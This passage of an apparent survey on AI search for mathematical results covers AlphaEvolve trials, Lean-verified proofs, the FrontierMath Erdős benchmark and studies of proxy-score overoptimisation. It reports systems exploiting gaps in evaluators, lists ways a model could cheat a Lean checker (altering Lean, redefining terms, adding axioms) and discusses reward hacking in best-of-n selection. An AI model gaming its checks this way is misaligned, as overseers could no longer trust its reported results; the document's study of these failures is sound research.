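The 75% match rate is hard to interpret. Novikov and colleagues think that many of the known constructions are already the best possible, in which case no system could have beaten them. A match may also mean little if the construction was in the base model's training data. And because the researchers chose problems whose answers a computer can grade, the 20% is not a success rate for open problems in general.

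### The 67-problem study

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and a colleague, 2025) reports trials of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. The researchers aimed to report every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most problems, improved on it on several and did not reach it on others.

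One success concerns a constant, C, in an inequality about functions that are never negative and are defined on an interval of length one half. As a mirrored copy of such a function slides across the original, the area under their product changes. The largest value of that area is always at least C times the square of the area under the original function. The problem is to find the largest C that works for every such function.

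Any example function gives an upper bound on C, because C has to work for that function too. A simple formula gives a bound of π/2, about 1.571, which once looked like the exact answer. A numerical search later found a function that lowered the bound to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered it further. The best lower bound was 1.28, which a better example cannot raise because a lower bound has to hold for all functions. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, so for many of the 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues could use it on only one of the two bounds.

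Ramsey numbers have the same asymmetry between lower and upper bounds. R(3, 3) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Five people can avoid both if they sit in a circle and each knows only the two neighbours, which proves that R(3, 3) is at least six. Proving that it is at most six requires showing that no arrangement of six people avoids both. In 2026, Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to raise the best known lower bounds on five larger Ramsey numbers by one each. A program can check such arrangements exactly, but finding them does not improve the upper bounds.

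AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as a candidate improved. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. A score that counted touching cylinders would not change as two cylinders moved closer together, until they met. Georgiev and colleagues instead based the score on the distances between cylinders, and the search was faster and more successful. They also got better results when one run covered a family of related problems. Sometimes the system exploited gaps in an evaluator, for instance when the evaluator checked a condition on a whole function only at separate points.

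Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and they concede that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. This account is plausible, but it is partly a judgement in hindsight, since any problem that AlphaEvolve solves will look as if standard ideas were enough. Georgiev and colleagues also suggest that mathematicians could label an inequality "AlphaEvolve-hard" if the system fails on it, as a rough measure of difficulty.

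### From a pattern to a checked proof

A construction that works for every size needs a proof, and Georgiev and colleagues obtained one from other AI systems for the finite-field Kakeya problem. In this problem, each coordinate of a point is a remainder on division by a prime number p, so three-dimensional space has only p³ points and every line has p points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. With p = 5, the space has 125 points and 31 directions. Thirty-one separate lines would need 155 points, so the lines have to share points.

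The researchers used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average fraction of the space that its sets filled, over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (53 points for p = 5). This is a slight improvement on an earlier construction, which had the same first two terms and differed only in the smaller remaining terms.

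The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula for the size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into one that a computer could check line by line. It could do this because the argument was long but elementary, and the library of formal mathematics already contained every fact it needed.

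In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a good construction. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which are much deeper mathematics, and AlphaProof could not formalise it. The mathematicians also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand. They noticed that, outside a three-dimensional part of the space, the construction matched a published one up to trivial changes of variable. They had not given AlphaEvolve that publication, but it may have been in the base model's training data.

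The related Nikodym problem went less well. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. For a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, a known construction leaves out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of q log q. For q = 10,201, that is roughly a hundred thousand points instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. It matched the known construction only after the researchers told it that this size was possible. In three dimensions, it proposed complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and got a better construction that beat the previous record.

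### Proof assistants as exact evaluators

AlphaProof wrote its proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs in a formal language, where each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Lean passes every finished proof to a small core program, the kernel, which rejects any proof with a gap. This makes Lean close to an ideal exact evaluator for a search loop, and it can check proofs of general statements as well as specific mathematical objects.

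Lean can also check the lemmas of a proof one at a time, so a loop can keep the ones that pass. This gives the loop some of the benefit of a partial score. But a correct lemma may have no use in the final proof, and Lean cannot measure whether it brings the loop any closer to one.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture claims that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for three different positive whole numbers x, y and z. If someone left out "above 2" when writing this in Lean, the statement would be false, because 4/1 is 4 and three such fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. A search program could disprove it immediately, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the actual conjecture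 would still be open.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems. In their discussion of the experiment, Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the other three depends on the meaning of "density", which has several precise definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and it remains open under a third.

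The 353 statements came from *Formal Conjectures*, a library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Its maintainers rely on careful human review to catch wrong statements. They also planned to run AlphaProof on the library from time to time, because if a program settles a famous open problem in a few minutes, the formal statement is probably wrong.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, built a test around this kind of evaluator in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from those still open. He picked ones he considered interesting, difficult and worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model solves a task by proving the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture can still have a solution. Earlier benchmarks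 of open problems require the model to find an object that a program can check, so a task is impossible if no such object exists. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers of one such benchmark estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable.

The model works in a closed environment without internet access, where it can run Lean on its drafts and search 476,000 mathematics papers. It hands over only the text of its proof. A separate program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then does the checking:

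- it compiles the proof in isolation from the model's environment;
- it requires the theorem, and every definition that the theorem depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy;
- it rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones;
- it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

A model therefore gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or assuming the conjecture as an axiom. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolation from the model, and the 68 formal statements. Fifty of the statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

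Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. The table combines all of Astra's attempts.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
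|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Extra attempts raised the number of conjectures Astra solved from two to five, but the computing cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Astra solved two conjectures every time, three some of the time and the other 56 never. The same spread of difficulty flattened the coverage curves for repeated sampling. Zero successes in 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved conjectures suggest that Astra's average chance was below about 2% per attempt. An exact evaluator was available throughout, so the obstacle was the model's ability to produce a proof within the budget.

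The comparison between models supports the same conclusion, because all five had the same scaffold, evaluator and budget. A lead of two problems to none is small, but Astra succeeded repeatedly on both, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Because proofs had to be written in Lean, the results may understate the models' ability. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper cited. A model that found such an argument for one of the 68 conjectures would probably run out of money before formalising it.

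The number of solved conjectures has since risen quickly. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved, either by AI or by people. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include the claimed bound on the matrix multiplication exponent mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive reasoning service.

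OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 families equal about 9% of that number, but this is not a success rate. A family can contain several results, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only what it judged significant. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve, but it has not done so.

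It is also unclear how much search went into the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the model did much of this work without an outside loop such as AlphaEvolve's, much as o3 replaced the hand-built selection methods for programming contests. But the agent still had plenty of time to try and discard ideas during three hours of computing. Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

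OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

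In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human readers will find it hard to check those proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

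A valid Lean proof may not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. An error in the written proof could therefore go unnoticed even after the Lean proof has been checked.

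On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. A committee of physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month and then released it with assessments. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in the text. He objects to the claims about what was proved. OpenAI described one part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, but Woit points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

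## Controlled comparisons: what the search, the model and the people each contribute

Trials on many problems show what a complete system can do, but not how much the search loop, the base model and the people who set up the problem each contribute. Researchers have mostly studied this on problems from AlphaEvolve's list, whose answers a computer can check exactly.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

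Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing problem. They compared the full system with five reduced versions:

- without evolution, the prompt always contains the same starting program, so better programs never feed back into it;
- without context, the prompt contains no added information about the problem;
- with the small model only, the stronger model contributes no candidates;
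- with one function only, the model can change how the program measures its error but can't change the rest of the file;
- without evolved prompts, the model can't suggest instructions for later prompts.

Novikov and colleagues tested the versions without evolution and without context on both tasks, and the others only on matrix multiplication. The full system scored highest on both tasks, and they conclude that every component contributes significantly. The version without evolution matters most for the competence bound. It has the same evaluator, models and budget as the full system and also keeps the best of many candidates, so the gap between their scores measures how much AlphaEvolve gains by building on its earlier programs.

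The evidence is limited, however. Novikov and colleagues ran each version three times and published curves averaged over several targets, so readers can't tell which records depended on which component. Removing one component at a time also doesn't measure how much each contributes. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, although removing both might ruin the results. The tests also compare AlphaEvolve only with reduced versions of itself, and a simpler method designed to work on its own might have done better.

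### Evolution against plain sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods of this kind against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the researchers had little reason to make it look bad.

Their first method, plain sampling, sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs each program for at most five minutes and keeps the best result. Their second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. It then adds to the prompt three randomly chosen programs that ran without errors, along with their results, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts over. Neither method has islands or a grid, and both use the scores only to pick the final winner, not to choose which programs to show the model.

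Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's list. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference. Lower is better for the uncertainty inequality, and higher is better for the rest.

| Problem | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
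|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

The simple methods also took only one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because the simple methods can run more programs at the same time.

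Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on other kinds of task. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem. On ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six. Plain sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. The model's first drafts in these competitions almost never ran, so the researchers had to let it revise each program until it worked. Even the simple methods therefore needed feedback there.

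The experiments suggest that at this budget most of the performance comes from the large number of candidates and the exact score, and that elaborate rules for choosing parents add little. They don't show that the competence bound is correct, because plain sampling is itself a search loop, and each program can also run its own numerical search for five minutes.

The weakest point is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Another run might have reversed some of the close results. They expect the pattern to hold at larger budgets, and cite the Tsoukalas team's proof search, in which a very simple loop competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

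### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

On the kissing number, the cheap runs fell far short of AlphaEvolve, which raised the record from 592 spheres to 593. Neither simple method got past 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. OpenEvolve, which Gideoni and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, reached 348.

Gideoni and colleagues note that models usually try to build the whole arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. The researchers designed sequential sampling partly for such problems, but it did no better than plain sampling. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more knowledge of the problem in its prompt, so the gap may not be due to its evolutionary search.

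AlphaEvolve's ablation is close to the comparison that would settle this, because the version without evolution amounts to plain sampling with the same prompts and budget. That version did worse than the full system on kissing numbers, but the published curve combines results across targets, so it doesn't show how many spheres that version reached in 11 dimensions.

### CodeEvolve

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for evolution. Its open-source system combines islands and a MAP-Elites grid with prompts that show the model several other programs and the current program's ancestors. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with a plainer evolutionary loop and with a version that always started from the same program. They tested each three times on packing 32 circles, and only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's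 result. On 26 circles, the plainer loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

They also gave ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve the same open model and evaluation budget. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. ShinkaEvolve's three runs on 26 circles averaged 2.476, and the best reached 2.616, below the 2.63598 it reached with Gemini models in the study by Gideoni and colleagues.

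The two studies may disagree because they used different base models. A strong model might often write a good optimiser in one attempt, leaving the loop little to add, while a weaker model might need more help from earlier programs. This is a guess, because the studies also used different prompts, settings and budgets. Developers also know how to get the best from their own system. Gideoni and colleagues had to adjust ShinkaEvolve's settings before it could compete with their simple methods.

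Assumpção and colleagues say that no single component is enough, but versions of CodeEvolve that showed the model two or three other programs and no ancestors also beat AlphaEvolve on the 32-circle problem. CodeEvolve's best result on that problem is only slightly better than AlphaEvolve's, by less than 0.1%.

### A scientific method that did not help

An ablation can also disprove a developer's explanation of a success. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that must follow the steps of the scientific method. In each cycle it states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes and tests code, and compares the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent receives a radical new assumption and an idea from an unrelated field, such as architecture, to push it in a new direction.

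The task was to find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The agent wrote an algorithm that separated real binding sequences from shuffled ones better than STREME, a standard tool. The algorithm's average score across 132 proteins was 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times as fast. These results alone don't show that the scientific method was responsible for the improvement.

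Smith then preregistered ten ablations and compared each version with separate single attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the single attempts. The full system scored below the single attempts and used seven to eight times as much text. A minimal loop, which showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt, had the best score and the best score relative to the text it used. On a separate genomic benchmark, the best program from a loop and the best from a single attempt scored within 0.002 of each other.

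Smith concludes that such agents sample, select and recombine what they learned in training, and do not reason their way to anything new. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that this scaffolding didn't help GLM-4.7 on this task. It doesn't show that feedback is useless, since the winning version fed the last attempt back to the model. Smith also suggests that detailed reports on which proteins a program handled badly may have been the most valuable part of the system. The evidence for that is weaker, because the benchmark, scoring and prompts changed at about the same time as those reports were restored.

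### When the score is noisy

An exact score, such as the number of spheres, doesn't vary between measurements. Other scores do, and Gideoni and colleagues show how much this variation can harm a search. They had search methods design scaffolds that used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. The search kept the scaffold with the highest accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, measured with three attempts per question. The researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions.

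Besides ShinkaEvolve, the researchers tried plain sampling of 50 designs and an earlier system called ADAS. The designs selected by all three methods did worse on the 2025 questions than a majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question. From the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than ten points for the designs found by search, but by only about five for majority voting. When the researchers retested the selected designs on the 2024 questions, with ten attempts each, the scores were lower than those recorded during the search.

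The theory of search with a flawed checker predicts this loss. Figures from Gideoni and colleagues imply that measuring a design's accuracy with three attempts per question leaves a typical error of about two points. If 50 designs were equally good, the one with the highest score would then appear about five points better than it was, which is close to the extra drop the searched designs had.

Re-testing the most promising designs helps. Gideoni and colleagues re-tested the top fifth with more attempts and compared whole sets of scores instead of single averages. They estimate that this takes half the resources of testing every design more thoroughly. Plain sampling then found a design about as good as a ten-way majority vote, which a programmer can write in a few lines.

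### The formulation and the prompt

People decide what kind of object a program may return, and that decision can limit the result more than the choice of search method does. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The aim is to find a function for which both stop being negative as close to zero as possible. In the usual formulation, programs combine four standard polynomials. AlphaEvolve and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached the same bound, 0.3521, an improvement on the earlier 0.3523.

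Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one that search had produced. Narrowing the choices in the packing problem had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited each circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

They infer that different methods reach about the same limit and that people set that limit. This fits problems like this one, where a solution consists of a few numbers that a standard optimiser can tune, but it fits the kissing number problem badly, because the low-compute methods stopped far below a known solution.

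The effect of hints in the prompt is harder to measure. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, recommends larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and suggests a particular software package for adjusting the radii. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in three runs out of three. With a prompt that had almost no such advice, it did so in one out of three. Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints helped. If they had made no difference and four of the six runs had succeeded anyway, there would still have been a one in five chance that all three runs with hints were among the successes.

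The same hints did not help the simple methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for plain sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore mixes the quality of the search with the quality of the hints.

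Georgiev and colleagues saw a larger effect on the Nikodym problem. When they told AlphaEvolve what size to aim for but gave it no method, it immediately found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q^1.5, and later found several different constructions as good as the known one. The target may have led the model to recall published work, or kept the search from settling for an easier type of construction. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In another run, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper containing a complicated construction, which it reproduced in a few hundred iterations and improved slightly for small primes.

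They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem. They base this on their experience from many runs, not on a controlled trial, but it suggests that published records partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the prompts.

### Stronger and weaker models

Georgiev and colleagues compared two base models inside AlphaEvolve on the autocorrelation problem with the constant C. The stronger model cost about 15 times as much for input text and 30 times as much for output. In 50 runs with the cheaper model and 20 with the stronger one, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to make the same progress. If the calls were of similar length, the stronger model cost roughly 7 to 15 times as much overall. The least expensive way to beat the published bound was to run the cheaper model many times, which cost a few dollars in total.

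On Nikodym sets, by contrast, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Both outcomes fit the theory of sampling if the cheap model's chance of success is only moderately lower on the first problem but thousands of times lower on Nikodym sets.

CodeEvolve's results are similar. On 26 circles, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B beat AlphaEvolve's result after about 900 calls costing $6, while Gemini 2.5 models needed about 400 calls and $35. The Gemini models did better on both hexagon-packing problems, where the open model stayed further from AlphaEvolve's results. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker model proposed different ideas, so the model that gives the best single answers may not be the best one to use in a loop.

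### Classical optimisers

None of these comparisons includes the optimisation software that existed before language models. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) makes that comparison for hexagon packing, where the aim is to fit a given number of identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Berthold and colleagues had written this problem as a set of equations and inequalities and given it to general-purpose solvers, including FICO Xpress and SCIP.

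The table gives the side length of the outer hexagon, so lower is better.

| Hexagons | Earlier human record | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve, edited by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | – | 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | – | 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

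The solvers beat AlphaEvolve on both of its packing sizes. These records could therefore be reached and improved without a language model, though experts still had to write the equations. Berthold and colleagues published after AlphaEvolve, so they could know that packings better than the old records existed. This may have helped them, since a target alone helped AlphaEvolve on Nikodym sets.

ImprovEvolve combines the two approaches. The language model writes three functions, which create a starting arrangement, improve it and disturb it. A fixed program then alternates disturbance with improvement and never accepts a worse arrangement. This is a variant of basin-hopping, a method from 1997. When Kravatskiy and colleagues had the same evolutionary framework evolve whole programs instead, the best result for 11 hexagons was 3.9296. The three-function division, which a person had chosen, improved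 this to 3.9245.

People contributed again on the larger sizes. Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved their program only on 11 hexagons. Unchanged, it did worse than the earlier human record on 23 hexagons. An expert then replaced its optimisation routine, softened some penalties and loosened some limits, and the edited program beat the solvers on 17 and 23.

On the second autocorrelation inequality, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 by itself, below the 0.96102 AlphaEvolve had already reached. It reached 0.96258 after a person modified the program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution, a function with 50,000 steps. Kravatskiy and colleagues list no solver result for that problem.

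## Experiments and case reports in which search exploited the score

When the evaluator is only a proxy, a loop can raise the score without improving the result. **Overoptimisation** means selecting so hard on a proxy score that true quality levels off or falls. Theory predicts it for some kinds of evaluator error, and experiments can show how much search is possible with a real proxy before it happens.

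### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement by OpenAI researchers on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math word problems they collected. They trained one GPT-3 model to write solutions and a second, the verifier, to estimate the chance that a solution is right. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest estimate. With this selection, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered once.

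In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose as the search grew to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also suspect that the verifier relied on rough clues instead of checking the reasoning closely, because a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than a large verifier paired with a small one.

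Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about 30. A wrong solution with an abnormally high score can't win the vote alone. But voting only works when many solutions can agree on an answer, so it would reject a correct discovery that appears once in a million samples.

Gao and colleagues then looked for a formula. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold score. For the best of n samples, the gain in gold score followed the curve

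R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of search pressure introduced earlier, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the best result comes from choosing among 19 candidates, where the divergence is about 2, the gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 8, or about 8,100 candidates.

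Larger proxies gave better gold scores. A larger base model gained less from selection, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, so in this experiment a better base model didn't allow harder selection on the same proxy. The design is weak in that the gold score also comes from a model. The experiment shows how a proxy's scores depart from those of the gold model it imitates as selection gets harder, but people might have judged the selected answers differently.

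Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They prove this for a simplified model with normally distributed quality. The formula also closely fits their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

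The divergence of best-of-n sampling grows with the logarithm of n, so under this law the number of candidates worth drawing rises roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain rises far more slowly and, ignoring constants, would increase by only about 22% if comparisons went from 10,000 to a million.

### Measurements against known answers

Researchers don't need a gold model for mathematics and logic problems with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer such problems up to 512 times each and used an open reward model to pick the answer. They also tested a penalty on unusual answers, for which they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The penalty is the size of this network's error, which is larger on answers unlike those it has seen.

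| Share of answers correct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best result at any number of samples | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 samples | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 samples | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 samples | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, heavy selection by the reward model cut accuracy by nine-tenths. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty on unusual answers helps when typical answers are more likely to be right, but a loop that uses it would miss answers that the base model rarely writes, much as a quantilizer would.

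Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy starts to fall as candidates are added in some cases but not in others. They used six reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected for 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With few candidates, the group with the higher average usually supplies the winner, but with many, the winner comes from the extreme scores, and the group with the wider spread has more of them.

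If both groups have normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose the average scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 23 candidates if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, and at about 270,000 if theirs is 1.2. A safe number of samples for one reward model can therefore be far too many for another that looks similar. When right answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually rises towards 100%, and some of the real combinations did keep improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same four possibilities: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and an immediate decline.

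Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a rule for stopping early. The program fits two normal curves to the scores so far and assumes that the higher group contains the right answers. It stops if the lower group has the wider spread and the estimated crossover has passed, but never before 32 samples. Where accuracy would otherwise fall, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation. Where accuracy keeps rising, stopping early can only reduce accuracy. The assumption is least reliable on the hardest problems, where nearly every answer is wrong and both groups may consist of wrong answers.

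### Visible tests and hidden tests

In many practical loops, the evaluator is a program's tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such tests leave out. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. An agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests then check the features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations, so a program that fully meets it passes both sets of tests.

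Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap widened with task size. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

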